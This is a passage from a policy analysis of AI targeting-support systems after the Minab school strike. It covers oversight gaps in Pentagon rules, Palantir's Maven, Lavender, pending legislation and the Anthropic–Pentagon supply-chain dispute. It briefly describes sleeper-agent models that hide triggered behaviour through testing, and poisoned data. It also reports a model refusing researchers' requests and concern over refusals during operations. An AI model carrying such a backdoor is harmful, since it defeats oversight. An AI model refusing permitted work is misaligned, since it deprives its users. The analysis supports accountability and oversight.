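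Palantir's reply may describe its contract fairly, and Bloomberg reported that the company has since built tools for re-reviewing the intelligence behind a target. But if the reply is accurate, Central Command staff were relying on a check that Palantir did not think it was providing. They could have discovered this before the war by giving Maven 20 records they knew were out of date and counting how many it flagged.

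The evidence for over-reliance still comes second-hand, from unnamed officials describing an unpublished investigation. Some of them may prefer an explanation that shifts part of the blame to a contractor. They also listed faulty intelligence, old imagery, staff cuts and haste, and nobody has said publicly how much each contributed. If the staff had not expected Maven to flag old records, they might have checked the site themselves, or they might not have had enough time and people to do so.

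### An investigation without a report

A battle damage assessment normally has three phases. At Minab, analysts finished the first two within a week and confirmed that the US military was responsible, according to Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it was relaying CNN's report on the delay, which The Jerusalem Post also covered in *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The third phase is a review of all the available information to establish what led to the result. As of July, the Pentagon had not authorised it, and one source told CNN that Central Command had blocked anyone from looking into the strike.

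DIA usually carries out the third phase. It also supplied the outdated data and is responsible for MIDB and MARS, so it would have been investigating its own work. That is a good reason to have someone else do or check the review, rather than to skip it.

A separate investigation began in March. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, and the general submitted the results in April. In July, Central Command was still reviewing them, and President Trump, who had earlier blamed Iran, said it might never be possible to determine fault. The investigation was officially still under way in October, when, according to Bloomberg's sources, advisers to the defence secretary told Pentagon staff that they intended to hold the report until after the November midterm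 elections.

The elections have passed with no sign that the Pentagon has published the report. The causes of the strike remained undisclosed as of 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian regional site's summary of an article in The Atlantic. The UN-backed mission has published its own report, which found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and at a sports complex in Lamerd. That report is not binding, and the mission did not investigate how American staff handled the file.

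### Which measure each failure needed

An output check at the vetting stage could have saved the school if the reviewer had used a source other than MIDB. A current satellite photograph, a public map or the business listings that Reuters found would each have given the reviewer reason to doubt the record within minutes. Repeating the earlier reviews would probably have achieved nothing, since several people had already looked at the building and left the record unchanged. The civilian-harm team was well placed to make an independent check because its members would have been looking for civilians rather than a naval base.

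The check itself worked, because the analyst looked at the site and recorded in 2019 that it had changed. But the remark needed a named owner, and nobody was responsible for transferring it to the other system and deciding whether the file was still right. Linking the two databases would have helped, but the remark could still have gone unread among thousands of others. The analyst reportedly told one other person, and it isn't known whether that person had any duty to act. An owner of the Minab file would have had to accept or reject the remark in writing, and later reviewers would have found that decision.

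As far as anyone has reported, the Minab record was not an AI output, so giving it a named owner extends that idea beyond the weight of AI flags. The owner's job would have been much the same. They would have had to state how old the evidence was and keep that statement beside the target's name, for example "Naval facility. Last imagery 2019." An officer with a thousand targets to approve could have acted on a note that short.

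The integrators who fitted Maven into Central Command's work should also have taken responsibility for the reliance on it. They should have tested whether it flagged old records and told its users the result. Later reviewers couldn't have found this out, because each saw one target at a time and would have had no way of knowing what the software was failing to flag across the whole list.

If the officers' account of Gaza is accurate, both measures were missing there. A review of the raw intelligence could have caught some of the men whom Lavender wrongly marked, and a new check just before each strike could have spared families when the target had already left their house. Reviewing individual targets would not have fixed the moving threshold. Someone needed to be responsible for each change to it and for measuring the error rate again afterwards. Without a record of which strikes in Somalia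 involved AI, nobody outside the military can tell whether either measure failed there.

Neither measure would have helped much at Minab unless the people responsible could hold a target back. Even if the owner of the file had written that the last image was seven years old, and the one remaining member of the civilian-harm team had asked for a new one, somebody would still have had to drop the compound from the opening assault until the new image arrived. Holding back one target out of more than 1,000 would have had very little effect on the operation. The effect would have been greater if many others had to be held back because their records were just as old, and the Pentagon has not said how many targets rested on such records.

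## What rules, contracts and suppliers require

Under the revised American targeting doctrine, a commander may choose whether to have targets vetted. Most other rules on military AI allow similar discretion. They call for human judgement or responsible use, but seldom require anyone to check an output at a particular stage and hardly ever make a named person responsible for how much weight it gets.

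### A directive written for weapons

The Pentagon's main policy in this area is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" is open to interpretation, as Lyngaas points out in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a CNN report from May 2026.

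Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that the directive doesn't cover decision support, because software that analyses intelligence, proposes targets or ranks courses of action is not a weapon. They think such software has escaped scrutiny because a human still authorises the attack, even though the software has already shaped the choice.

Their reading seems right. When CNN asked for the latest legal guidance on using AI in war, a Pentagon official cited the directive and said that a human operator has always been in the loop "when using autonomous capabilities". The official added that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of any AI tool, which establishes only who is accountable for the decision.

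Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive so that one person in the chain of command is accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets. Human operators would have to carefully review every such target at each stage of the targeting cycle. The extended directive would also call for legal reviews of the software, and for logs that include the model's reasoning traces, which are the steps a language model writes out before it answers.

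This is close to a binding output check, but its wording would need revision. The officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets also reviewed every target. A rule that requires review without specifying what evidence to consult would probably produce more reviews of that kind. The accountable individual would most naturally be the commander who approves the strike, but commanders are already responsible, and naming them would not make it easier to find an analyst who gave a weak flag too much weight.

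A model's written reasoning trace may not match whatever produced its answer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways partly allow for this by suggesting that buyers choose only systems that produce faithful traces, and that suppliers declare where a system can't be interpreted.

### Principles and paperwork

A 2021 Pentagon memo set out six tenets of responsible AI, which cover decision support and include verification and real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported on how well projects follow them. It surveyed 10 officials working on 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Some of these projects identify targets automatically or process surveillance data.

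KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that most of the officials had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets. But four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, the three officials who didn't know about monitoring had probably not seen a plan for it.

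Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets are "a memo" and not a department instruction. The division that teaches staff about them was authorized to hire 10 people but had only three in February. Meanwhile, pressure to adopt AI was growing. Another Pentagon memo, from January 2026, committed the department to becoming an "'AI-first' warfighting force".

In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) looked for the same gap in the procurement rules. They examined the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software, and the policies and guidance around it. They used policy scenario analysis, which tests rules on an invented case before anyone has to apply them to a real one.

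The invented case was a program that combines optical imagery, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator. Lugo and Davis traced it through the planning documents its managers would have to write. For comparison, they did the same for an ordinary program that plans fuel-efficient flights. They rated the rules on five concerns. "Explicit" meant a rule gave a direct mandate, role, trigger or content requirement. "Partial" meant relevant guidance existed but was too vague to apply consistently, and "Absent" meant there was no meaningful guidance.

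| Concern | Rating for the targeting program | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | Much of the AI-specific advice is in supplementary guidance that an office could miss |
| Training data | Partial | Where data came from, how good the labels are, which version was used |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | Which data and model produced a given release |
| Maintenance | Partial | When falling performance should trigger retraining or fresh approval |
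| Human oversight | Partial | Any required oversight plan or review gate |

The pathway has review gates, where a program must stop until someone approves it, but none of them requires anyone to verify that operators can supervise and override the software. A manager could therefore move the targeting program from planning into development without designing a way for operators to refuse its recommendations. The same rules worked well enough for the flight planner, because a person can check a route against fuel, weight and weather.

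The gap in maintenance could be just as harmful. Lugo and Davis warn that managers may treat a retrained model as a routine software update. The army could then install a new version of the depot detector without repeating the January trial.

One author, who has experience of defence procurement, assigned all the ratings, and another coder might have drawn the line between "Explicit" and "Partial" elsewhere. The study also examined documents rather than programs, and a conscientious office could write an oversight plan without being told to. But the central finding on oversight depends little on the coder's judgement, because anyone can check that the pathway's instruction doesn't require such a plan. The GAO survey of people on real projects also supports this finding.

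### The defence policy bill for 2027

Congress could close some of these gaps through the annual defence policy bill. The House and Senate committees have approached the problem differently.

A House amendment would require the Pentagon to write or revise a policy for AI that may "materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*, the wording specifically includes target development, weaponeering (matching weapons to targets) and recommendations to engage. Clark, a Hudson Institute analyst quoted in the magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, read it as a demand to govern the systems used to plan strikes in Iran. The amendment would address Rosen and Anderson-Samways's point about scope, but the Pentagon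 would write the policy and could again rely on appeals to appropriate judgement.

The Senate committee reported its own bill, *S. 4784* (2026), on 15 June. It includes a provision by Senator Mark Kelly that would write Directive 3000.09 into law, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). That alone would leave the directive's gap in place, but the committee's description, quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), refers to a review process for "autonomous weapons and AI", with standards for human judgement, testing requirements and prohibited uses. Whether this covers a system like Maven would depend on how the final text defines AI.

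The Senate bill would also create a central repository of data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Data on near misses would be especially valuable because if a vetting officer in one command discovers that software has flagged a bakery, other commands currently have no obvious way to find out. A record of such cases would help integrators estimate error rates, provided reviewers reported the flags they rejected and someone also counted the flags they accepted.

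Congress is also considering separate bills, including *S. 4656* (2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced to provide for "secure and accountable use" of AI. A critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft questioned the value of such a law when an under secretary may approve "high consequence" uses such as lethal targeting support. Senior approval identifies a responsible person, but an under secretary who approves a whole category of use in advance can't check individual targets.

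Both chambers also want the Minab investigation released. The Straits Times reports that the House bill would give the Pentagon 30 days from completion to send the final report to the committee. Officials said in October that the report had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. The deadline would do little as long as the Pentagon decides when the report is complete.

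None of this was law by early December 2026. Congress returned from the midterm elections with little time to negotiate a final text, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), and Democrats will control both chambers from January. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine expected negotiators to settle the bill together with defence spending, which would tie the AI provisions to an unrelated budget dispute.

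An earlier law, the defence policy act for fiscal 2026, created a team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework could give integrators better error rates to start from, though assessing a model is different from checking the output a targeting cell receives on a particular day.

### Britain, NATO and talks between states

*JSP 936* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, comes closer to naming someone responsible. It applies to AI across defence, including decision support, and requires defence organisations to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. An inquiry would then know whom to ask about how an organisation manages its AI. That officer is too senior to decide how much weight a single flag should get in an assessment, so an all-source analyst would still need to be responsible for that decision.

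NATO's principles of responsible use, which the allies adopted in 2021, call for clear human responsibility but do not specify who is responsible. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in The Hague in 2023, have produced non-binding texts. The AutoPractices toolkit, from researchers at the University of Southern Denmark, offers voluntary guidance on preserving human agency.

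In November 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions, according to the US treasury secretary. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how this will work or how anyone would monitor it. The principle may require very little of a state, because an officer who presses "accept" without looking is still involved in the decision.

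The 128 countries in the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons over the next two years. Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028* reports that some states had rejected the word "negotiate", and that the United States wanted five more years of work towards a non-binding text. Even a strong treaty on weapons that attack without a human decision would not cover software that recommends targets to a human.

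Human Rights Watch (2026) has also urged states to address decision support. It warns that the standard of civilian protection could gradually fall if states accept probabilistic outputs in place of legal assessment. This could happen without any state changing a rule, which is one reason rules should specify a check.

| Instrument | Does it reach decision support? | Check at a given stage | Named owner | Status |
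|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways read it | None for AI-proposed targets | None for an output's weight | In force |
| Pentagon's responsible AI tenets | Yes | None; they encourage monitoring | None | Guidance |
| Software Acquisition Pathway | Yes | Test strategy, but no oversight gate | Program manager, for the program | In force |
| House provision for 2027 | Yes, by name | Left to Pentagon policy | Left to Pentagon policy | Not yet law |
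| Senate provisions for 2027 | Depends on the final definition | Testing and human-judgement standards | None in the committee's summary | Not yet law |
| JSP 936 | Yes | Assurance of the system, not of each target | A senior officer in each organisation | In force |
| NATO principles and REAIM texts | Yes | None | None | Non-binding |
| Trump–Xi understanding | Perhaps | None | None | No published mechanism |
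| Geneva talks | No | Not yet written | Not yet written | Due by 2028 |

### What Palantir answers for

A contract can require things that a general policy does not specify. After the Minab strike, Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it. Some Central Command staff had reportedly left it to Maven to find such faults.

Palantir has a fair point about the data, since a software company can't visit a site in Iran to find out whether a naval building has become a school. But a supplier can take responsibility for how its product handles the data. It can specify whether the software compares a record with newer imagery, whether it displays the date of the last image, and what happens when a field is empty. If a contract listed the checks that the software performs and those it doesn't, users would at least know which checks they had to do themselves.

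Palantir has reportedly built tools since the strike for re-reviewing the intelligence behind a target. Whether they work as a check will depend on who is required to use them. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the AI that searches for signs of civilians is optional in the company's Target Workbench, which US Air Force targeting staff use. An optional tool can help a careful officer with time to spare, but staff are likely to skip it in a rush like the opening day of the Iran war, so a commander who wants the check has to order it.

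### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-known dispute about supplier terms concerns uses of AI other than decision support. Anthropic makes Claude, a family of language models that Maven reportedly incorporates. In talks that collapsed early in 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The designation allowed the Pentagon to bar its contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

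The Pentagon argues that a supplier's restrictions could stop a model from working in the middle of an operation. According to the government's evidence, the model had refused requests from researchers at one agency, and the company had objected that a potential operation would break its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the department's concern that people could die if a model refused requests during active operations. A commander whose plan depends on a tool does need to know that it will work.

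Anthropic argues that the government punished it for insisting on limits and for speaking publicly about them. It also argues that a risk designation requires evidence of malice, and that nobody has produced any. In October, 17 former national security officials supported its challenge. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that the Pentagon had announced its decision before supplying reasons for it. They also warned that companies won't build in safeguards if they can be excluded for any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes.

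The courts have split over the two designations. In August a federal judge in California ruled one invalid and found it was retaliation for protected speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, because the majority read the law behind it as requiring a reasonable concern, not a hostile supplier. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, which the government opposed on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

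The two sides describe the restrictions differently. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the Pentagon's research, telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. A ban on battlefield management could cover much targeting software. But most accounts of the failed talks mention only surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and CNN's sources said that commanders in the Iran war received possible targets that Claude had helped flag.

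If those two limits are the whole disagreement, neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic is asking for a check on AI outputs. The Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" includes a lawful strike that a human approves after 20 seconds, and Anthropic's exclusion of fully autonomous weapons doesn't rule out such a strike. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that, across the industry, talk of fully autonomous weapons draws attention away from the decision-support tools that companies including Google, OpenAI, xAI and Palantir are helping to build now.

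### What a supplier can verify from outside

If a laboratory's terms did require a check at a particular stage, such as a human vetting every building its model flags, the laboratory would have trouble finding out whether anyone complied.

Before delivery, the supplier can test the model thoroughly, checking how often it is wrong on images the supplier has permission to see, whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy, and which requests it refuses. The customer can help by supplying test data that resemble the conditions of use. Lugo and Davis point to federal guidance that already supports contract terms of this kind, including continued testing after purchase and performance standards that each new version must meet before replacing the old one.

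After delivery to a classified network, the supplier may see very little of how its model is used. In the court case, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was deployed, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court relied instead on Anthropic having trained the model and being able, in theory, to send updates. A company that can influence a model only through training and updates cannot watch how analysts use it. Unless the customer reports back, the company won't know what the model flagged, who looked at it or what the missile hit.

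Tests before delivery can also miss deliberate tampering. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe "sleeper agents", models that behave normally in testing and change their behaviour when a particular trigger appears. Researchers have built such models in experiments, where the hidden behaviour can survive standard safety measures. There is no public evidence of one in a targeting system, but the possibility means a supplier's test certificate can't replace checks on the outputs.

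Responsibility becomes harder to trace when an AI laboratory's model runs inside another company's platform on government data. Lugo and Davis note that a program office may not be able to tell whether a targeting failure came from a flaw in the code, poisoned data, a compromised model or some other component. The laboratory can examine its model and the platform company can examine its software, but only the armed force has the target folder. All three may truthfully report that their own part worked if nobody recorded which versions were running together that day.

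A force could still give suppliers useful evidence without revealing any targets. Each month, it could report overall figures for how many outputs reviewers saw, how many they rejected and how long they typically took. If reviewers rejected far fewer outputs than a spot check had found to be wrong, the supplier could warn the customer, or withhold the next version if the contract allowed it. But the figures would come from the customer, and a unit could manipulate them. A security-cleared auditor who could open a sample of the files would be harder to fool.

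### The case against binding checks

Officers and officials have serious reasons to resist a rule that requires a check at every stage, and the most obvious is speed. In war, whoever observes, decides and acts fastest has an advantage. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) is cautious about autonomy but accepts that AI can process information at a scale and speed no human team can match. Michael Kurilla, a retired general who led Central Command, said the command had built a system that could strike more than a thousand targets every 24 hours. At that rate, ten-minute checks of each target at five stages would take about 70 people working 12-hour shifts.

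The United States may also have to fight a state that cares much less about civilian deaths and wouldn't wait for anyone to vet its targets. If American rules delayed an attack on a missile launcher, the enemy might fire first.

The Pentagon can add that the law already makes commanders responsible for limiting civilian harm, whatever technology they use. On this view, a good commander will order the checks a situation needs, and a rule written in Washington will sometimes require a unit under fire to make the wrong ones.

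The argument from speed is strongest for moving targets and weak for fixed ones such as the Minab compound. A ten-minute check on each of a thousand targets would take 14 people, which a command that can hit a thousand targets a day could staff. A binding rule could require the check only for buildings in populated areas and let commanders decide whether to check launchers in open country. It would still delay some urgent attacks on buildings, such as a house someone is firing from, so it would need an exception for troops in danger. Commanders would be tempted to use that exception too often.

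An enemy that skips its checks also wastes missiles on bakeries and water pipes. That may be acceptable in a short war for survival, when losing an hour matters more than wasting a few missiles. It is much harder to justify in a long air campaign against a weaker opponent, where the attacker usually has time to look again.

Some of the delay may also be avoidable. Just Security argues that the Pentagon has neglected and underfunded AI that could help it comply with the law and protect civilians. A tool that fetched a recent photograph and a public business listing for every flagged building would considerably shorten the reviewer's ten minutes and supply evidence the targeting software had not used.

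Command responsibility is a weaker objection than it appears, because commanders depend on what other people tell them. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that investigators of a strike like the one in Minab would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and any AI output that came with it. Lyngaas adds that the commander or the commander's advisers have to know where the intelligence comes from. A commander can answer the investigators only if someone recorded who checked the target, against what, and when.
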